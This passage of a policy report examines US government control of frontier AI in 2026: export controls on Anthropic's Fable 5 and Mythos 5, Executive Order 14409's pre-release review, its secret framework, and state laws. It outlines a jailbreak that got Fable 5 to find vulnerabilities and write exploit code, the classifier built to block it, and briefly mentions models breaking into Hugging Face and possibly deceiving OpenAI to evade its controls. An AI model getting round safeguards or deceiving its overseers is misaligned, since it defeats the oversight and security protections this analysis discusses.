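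The order's terms did not restrict American users. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and a single engineer on a work visa using Fable 5 in Chicago would have put the company in breach. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. The order also applied to the company's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that controls covering a developer's staff can lock out some of the researchers it needs to fix the problem.

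### Eighteen days of negotiation

On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Commerce to lift the controls. They accepted that the models could find flaws and write working exploits, but said other models could too, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where they met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts believe no developer can currently build such safeguards.

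Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, who would decide when to restore access, and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the order. Without such criteria, Anthropic could not know what repair would be sufficient.

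Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a cabinet secretary was now deciding which organisations could use Mythos 5.

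On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first for the US organisations approved on 26 June, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners. Anthropic was no longer legally required to do so under the June order, so the government kept some influence over who got access after its formal control had ended.

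### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the technical repair. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. To recognise this behaviour, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. That figure does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the earlier safeguards did.

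Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but its account has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

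Anthropic's promises may matter more than the classifier. Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He could reimpose controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, a threat that was absent from the 2023 White House commitments.

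Anthropic's own list is more detailed. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give officials early access to it and its safeguards and assign staff to help with the tests. It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its threat reports before publication. It will also set aside computing power for government research and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this continued existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

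The company also proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the third, because Anthropic had described it as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. A shared scale would have given both sides something more specific to argue about on 12 June than whether a jailbreak existed.

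### Does a prompt export anything?

Suppose an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Jose types a question into Fable 5. The model computes an answer on a server in the United States and the text appears on her screen, but the weights stay on the server. Because she is a foreign person, the law treats any release of controlled technology to her as an export to India, but it is difficult to identify what Anthropic has released.

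It has not released the weights. As a customer, she does not see them, the model's design or its source code. The government would have a much stronger case if she worked at Anthropic and could open the weights file, because the weights are the technology itself. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating her exchange with the model as a release is "a considerable stretch".

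If she flew home and sent the same prompt from Bangalore, the government would no longer need the deemed-export rule, but it would still have to show that something controlled had left the country. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to software on a server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it.

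The government could argue instead that using the model lets the engineer copy its abilities through distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations already address a similar risk in software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the translated version that computers run, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn an ordinary answer into an export when the possibility of reconstruction does not do the same for object code.

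The government's best argument is that the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives the engineer detailed instructions for building such software, those instructions may qualify, and Anthropic has plainly released them to her. This argument avoids the problem of the weights. It also fits the security concern, since a foreign intelligence service could do great damage with a model's answers without possessing the model.

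| What the engineer receives | Has Anthropic exported it? |
| --- | --- |
| A copy of the weights | Probably, if the weights are controlled |
| An answer about tax law | Very doubtful |
| Detailed help with building a controlled cyberweapon | Arguably, because the answer may itself be controlled technology |
| Thousands of answers, which she uses to train another model | Doubtful, by analogy with object code |

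The argument about answers covers only some of them, but Lutnick's order covered every answer to every foreign person. To justify that scope, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban could keep dangerous answers from reaching foreign persons. The order also did not identify any controlled item that Fable 5's answers would help someone build. Banning the model because it might produce such an answer comes close to controlling potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

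Commerce cited two legal powers, and both are open to question. The first, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert consulted by Reuters said the department had never used it before. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public-notice steps that they said the act requires. The second, in a regulation, allows Commerce to issue a letter where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. That could support keeping the models from someone working for Chinese or Russian intelligence, but it is a strange basis for restricting an Indian engineer in California or a British hospital.

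Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible but the facts murky. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The published regulations support Bullock's view of the order as Lutnick wrote it more than Rozenshtein's, which better fits a narrower order limited to weights or specific dangerous outputs. A court might still have deferred to the government on national security, particularly if it had seen classified evidence.

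### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied and negotiated, and one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, an American company, built its product with Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model, that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, and that no export classification covered access to a hosted model. It also argued that the models' output counts as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

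The 2018 act makes such cases hard to win because it exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on court review of agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution. Legion had a serious argument that the department had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that the company dropped the case after access returned. The government therefore used a doubtful power for 18 days without a judge ruling on it. Another developer that received the same letter would face the same uncertainty, and a company losing sales every day has good reason to settle before a court can rule.

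### Security or retaliation

Many observers saw the order as a continuation of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that view by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The previous October, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation in its own favour. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. In August a federal court found that officials had illegally punished the company for its criticism in the Pentagon dispute. That finding makes it easier to believe that officials had the same motive in June.

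In a post that Reece (2026) discusses, Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute was the reason for the controls. Several facts partly support him. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the officials who acted on it were at Treasury and Commerce, not the Pentagon. Officials had approved a long list of Mythos users only weeks earlier. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, whereas the Pentagon was still defending its designation in the autumn. In late June the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only company to face pressure.

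The stated reason, a jailbreak of Fable 5's filters, does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. The dispute over the partner list is a better explanation, because the government had learned that Mythos was reaching foreign companies it had not approved. An administration official also told Axios that other models did not meet the bar Mythos had set. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5 makes that claim credible for Mythos 5. The claim is a much weaker justification for the ban on Fable 5, because the jailbreak had not unlocked those stronger abilities.

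Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. No such assessment from before the order is public, and Anthropic says CAISI later praised the original safeguards. If officials had strong evidence on 12 June, they did not share it with Anthropic, which was supposed to fix the problem.

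Officials most likely acted out of both a real security worry and deep mistrust of Anthropic. They had reasons to fear wider access to Mythos, and they would probably have taken a warning from Amazon seriously whichever company had made the model. But 90 minutes is very little time to investigate a technical claim, and they might have given a developer they trusted longer. This doesn't prove that they set out to punish Anthropic, but it does show why a power to stop a release needs a fixed procedure that lets the developer see the evidence and gives it time to respond. Without one, outsiders would struggle to tell a justified order from a vindictive one.

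### What Commerce can still do

Commerce has not given up the claim of authority behind the withdrawn letter. Kessler told the committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that bypass the formally voluntary review process in President Trump's June executive order. One person familiar with the matter had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Even a developer that expects to beat Commerce in court may hold back a release that officials oppose, because its best model might be offline during the case.

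Commerce could make the power more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS add an entry to the control list's holding category for items not yet classified, stating which technical abilities bring a model under control. Every developer could then check its own models against the same threshold. The entry would not by itself make prompting a hosted model an export, so BIS would still have to defend its authority over hosted models. It would also reveal to foreign intelligence services roughly which abilities concern BIS, and officials may prefer to keep that secret.

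## June to December 2026: government review before release

On 21 May 2026, three weeks before the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on government review of frontier models, but he called off the signing that day. He told reporters he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The leaked draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* invited developers to give officials access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to others.

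His adviser David Sacks had reportedly made a similar case to him the night before, arguing that companies were already cooperating, that any federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Some reports gave a more mundane explanation, that the leading chief executives could not come to the ceremony. On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had recently urged Trump to sign.

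Sacks was right that companies were cooperating. On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure capabilities that filters would otherwise block. OpenAI and Anthropic had had testing agreements since 2024.

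Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The main change from the leaked draft was that the government's access fell from 90 days to 30. For a developer with a six-month lead over its rivals, 90 days would use up half the lead and 30 days about a sixth.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials until 1 August to set up the review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were responsible for the work. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. CISA helps protect civilian networks.

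The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can hack, and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that threshold. The director must consult CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but does not need their agreement.

President Biden's 2023 order used computing power as its threshold, so a developer could check its own records to see whether a model exceeded it. Under Order 14409, a developer can't know whether a model is covered until officials tell it. The new measure reflects the danger more directly than computing power does, but it is narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

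The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get early access. The 30 days come before release to these partners, although press reports often place them before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

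Section 3 contains a clause, also present in the May draft, that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's later actions, including the export controls on Anthropic, a "stark contradiction" of the order. These actions contradict the order's spirit more than its text, because the clause only stops officials from using section 3 as the basis for a licence, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as export law. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to hold the government to the clause.

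### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2 of the order dealt with the flaws that models find. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, CISA, and any AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that chose to join.

The clearinghouse addresses a problem that became obvious in the spring, when Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them. If three companies scan the same open-source software, its volunteers may receive three reports of one flaw, along with several false alarms. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute the patches.

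The Congressional Research Service identified two weaknesses in the clearinghouse. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget, and a central store of sensitive information about models and threats would attract attackers. A list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The NSA's involvement also creates a conflict of interest, because the agency uses undisclosed flaws to spy and may not want all of them fixed quickly.

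The order also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Three days later, a presidential memorandum directed national-security agencies to work with industry to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. Some agencies that would review new models were therefore also likely to be among their first users.

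### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company, Larkspur, is finishing a model, Finch. The order sets the 30-day maximum, but the company, the model and the other intervals are invented.

| Date | Step | How Larkspur could refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September | Larkspur asks officials whether Finch is likely to be covered | It need not ask |
| 14 September | The NSA tests Finch and its director finds that it is covered | It could withhold Finch from the test, but it has no vote on the finding |
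| 15 September | Officials begin up to 30 days of access, under agreed rules on security and confidentiality | It could deny access or offer fewer days |
| 1 October | Larkspur and officials draw up a list of trusted partners | It could reject officials' suggestions or choose partners alone |
| 15 October | Finch goes to the partners | It could release Finch to them sooner |
| 16 November | Finch goes on general sale | The order sets no condition for this step |

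Under the May draft, officials could have kept Finch from the partners until 14 December.

The order sets no penalty for any of these refusals. But if Larkspur started selling Finch on 15 September against officials' wishes, Commerce could send it a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, and Larkspur might lose its best model for weeks.

Asking the first question also makes later refusals harder. Once the NSA has found that Finch is covered, Larkspur can no longer say it didn't know the government considered the model dangerous. If an attacker then used Finch against a hospital, that finding would be very damaging to Larkspur in court. A developer that never asks avoids this problem but has to guess where the classified threshold lies.

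### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process in June, before officials had finished designing the framework. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), he also spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June.

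Two days later OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* explains that the government had requested the limit and that the company had told officials which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes stricter control, in which the government had to approve each customer, and reports that about 20 partners had access at launch. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected restrictions this severe.

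Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company said such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day. The government's request had delayed general access by 13 days.

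On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC described Gold Eagle, a newly launched clearinghouse programme, as a central body with authority over which partners get access. If that is accurate, a body that the order created to coordinate repairs now also controlled access to models. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

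The White House replied that participation was "voluntary". This is consistent with CNBC's report, because a company can freely join a scheme in which officials make the final decision on its partners. CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, which would be weak evidence on its own. But Lutnick had already approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the account of GPT-5.6's launch also supports the report. By July the government had a real say in who got early access to the best models of at least two developers.

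### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

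Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before officials went through it with a larger group at the White House on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

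Outsiders know the framework's contents from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national-security risk, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies review the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. They also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model reveals more about the product customers will get, but leaves the developer less time to fix problems before the planned launch.

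The framework would also limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, the framework would cover a company's use of its own unreleased models, which many proposals for governing AI miss. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face this summer was unreleased. The rule would also burden developers, because their engineers could lose access to their best model for a month while competitors kept working with theirs.

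The order does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models, but the framework leaves out open-weight ones. Officials told companies that the framework might include them later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The exclusion is odd on security grounds, because a government can still act against a hosted model after release, as it did in June, but can stop an open-weight model only before release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the exclusion will become harder to defend if open models approach closed ones in hacking ability.

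Including open models in the framework would still do little about the Chinese models that worry Washington most. According to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework works because companies want to stay in the US government's "good graces", a motive Chinese developers lack. An American rule for open models would mainly affect American developers such as Nvidia.

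The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to resemble the reviews already under way. These included reviews of GPT-5.6 and of Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which the government saw before its release in July. Both reviews began before the framework was complete, so they are limited evidence of how officials will use it.

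### Is it de facto licensing?

Critics with very different politics, including the liberal Center for American Progress, have called the new system de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for a permission no law requires. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the supposedly voluntary order had set up an involuntary approval regime. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result might be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden.

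Whether the label fits depends on who decides, on what legal basis, what happens if a developer refuses, and who can see or contest the decision. Formally, the NSA's director decides only whether a model is covered, and the developer decides when to release it. But the administration asked for a limited launch of GPT-5.6 and later approved a broad one, more than three weeks before the NSA's benchmark was due.

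The government needs no special legal power to make a request, and the order cites no particular statute. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The lack of a statute also weakens the government's position, because a developer that ignored a request would not be breaking the order. Officials would need another law to compel the developer, and their authority to use export law against hosted models is doubtful.

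The closest example of a refusal is the one that, according to Sacks, led to the June order against Anthropic. Commerce has since said it could also act against developers that bypass the review. Fear of the same treatment is a good explanation for why OpenAI accepted restrictions it had not expected and openly disliked. It can't explain all of the company's cooperation, because OpenAI was already working with the government on GPT-5.6 before the action against Anthropic.

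Outsiders can see very little of the process and have no formal way to contest it. An organisation left off a partner list may never learn that officials considered it, and a developer asked to wait receives no formal decision to appeal against.

The label therefore fits the launch of GPT-5.6, and probably those of other closed models with similar abilities, but not the many models that are open or less capable. Even where it fits, the system differs from ordinary licensing, in which a company can read the criteria, apply, expect an answer by a set date and appeal a refusal. Officials have gained considerable power over release dates without any of these constraints. But their power depends on developers choosing not to fight it, and a single well-argued lawsuit might greatly reduce it.

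Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Thierer's. She thinks the order contains the basis of a workable system but wrongly leaves participation voluntary. Her view is compatible with Heath's, since a law could make the review compulsory for every developer of a covered model and also require published rules and a right of appeal.

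### Who does the testing

The civilian testing centre at the Commerce Department is small and unstable. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's institute receives. Anthropic promised Project Glasswing free use of Mythos Preview worth ten times the centre's annual budget.

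In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also run it as acting director. The order gives NIST only a consulting role in the NSA's benchmark, and in August the White House was still deciding what part NIST and CISA would play in evaluations.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Anthropic and Commerce have cited the centre's work in their dispute over Fable 5. Published reports could show whether the centre's findings supported the shutdown, Anthropic's account of the safeguards, or both.

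Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry or the president. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it badly needs. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

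A testing body that reports to politicians can still be credible. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and it has published both the limits of Mythos Preview and its own failures during tests. Publishing helps outsiders notice if someone has softened a finding. CAISSI had stopped publishing and was moving closer to the White House, and the two changes together are more worrying than either alone.

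In early October, days after AI company heads signed voluntary commitments at the White House, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. In November the White House said Trump had formally established the force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks.

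The planned consultation is much broader than the August meeting on the framework. But the force also gives another intelligence official a leading role, alongside the NSA's director, and an intelligence chief can consult widely and still keep the reasons for a decision secret. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight of frontier models, argued in August that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

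### Secrecy and the companies outside the room

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. A company that has read the framework can plan its launch around the review and prepare the secure facilities, while a competitor that has not may discover weeks before a launch that officials expect a month of access.

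Secrecy may also affect which models customers choose. Some open-weight developers told Nolan that buyers might prefer closed models that the government had reviewed, while open models have no clear way to get a review. But developers of open models avoid the delay of a review, which could help them catch up.

Sources told Axios that many developers with less advanced models would probably fall outside the framework, so secrecy harms fewer companies. Those most at risk are developers approaching the frontier who took no part in the discussions, and they are also the companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

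Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that the framework was still evolving. National security is a strong reason to classify the benchmark, because its tasks might reveal unpatched flaws or methods the NSA itself uses. Developers could also train a model to score just below a published threshold, and the tasks would lose their value once they appeared in training data.

These reasons do not apply to the procedure, because foreign spies gain little from knowing how many days a review lasts, who signs the decision or how a company can object. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, drew this distinction when he told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The claim that the document is still changing is an even weaker argument for secrecy, since agencies often publish drafts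 and revise them later.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework. He argues that the agencies carrying out the framework cannot rely on executive privilege, which protects some of a president's confidential communications, and that final agency decisions are public records. If he succeeds, the agencies could still redact classified passages and companies' trade secrets, but the public would have much more information than it has now.

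### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can therefore catch a mistake. Officials will delay harmless models if the benchmark is too easy to pass, and if it misses a dangerous ability, the developer has little reason to complain.

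Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already do AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies involved and have secure facilities. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The US government already approves cloud services for federal use in a similar way.

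She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions an organisation performs. A bank that was refused early access could then check itself against them, and the public could ask why an organisation with no obvious role in critical infrastructure had been accepted.

Outside assessment would take time, and 30 days is already short. Liu considers the delay manageable because the centres have existing contracts and trained staff. A more serious weakness is that the centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The proposal is therefore a good remedy for mistakes but a much weaker one for abuse. An assessor might well report a technical error in the benchmark, but would find it harder to report that officials had held back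 a model for political reasons.

### The risk of political control

The Center for American Progress is mainly worried about abuse. It describes how an administration could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. Officials could also demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release.

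These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank opposes the president politically. The known history of GPT-5.6 does not resemble them, because the government approved its broad release within two weeks. The Center also accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

A court found that the administration retaliated in the Pentagon dispute, and the same administration could also misuse a list of trusted partners. Because it publishes neither the lists nor the criteria, outsiders can't tell a sound security decision from a favour. The Center proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on models but require disclosure and court review. Disclosure could be delayed briefly where immediate publication would help an attacker.

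## Bills and state laws in the United States, 2025 to 2026

By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws written for frontier models, but Congress had not. Federal legislators were negotiating over how much of the state laws to copy and how much to override.

### What a statute would add

A statute would have to state publicly which models it covers and what officials may do about them. By contrast, in 2026 Anthropic learned the terms of the June order from a letter, and developers learned the terms of the review framework in briefings. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Congress could also limit how long a restriction lasts, let the developer challenge it in court, and fund a testing centre. A law would be harder to undo than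 an executive order.

A statute would also strengthen the government's position. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any executive action of great economic and political importance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026 to strike down tariffs based on emergency powers, and that Legion LegalTech invoked it against the June order. If courts apply it to AI, officials will need a law that clearly allows them to stop a model.

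But a president who dislikes a law can leave its main post vacant or enforce it only rarely, and the law also depends on Congress continuing to fund it.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Anthropic (2025) preferred a federal law but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

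New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest of the act close to California's law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 |
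| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | The same group |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
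| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer can still drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause unilaterally, if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Large developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Anthropic was the first major company to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

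Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents, but the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a spy agency copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it to California. The break-in at Hugging Face would not count as a loss of control under the law because nobody was hurt, although it might still be a critical safety incident if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

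The fines are also small for companies of this size. A million dollars is less than a hundredth of a percent of Anthropic's valuation in February 2026. The laws probably affect companies more through published promises, which employees and journalists can compare with what a company does, than through fines.

Illinois has since joined them with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

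### Attempts to override US state laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that winter with the annual defence bill, but failed (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

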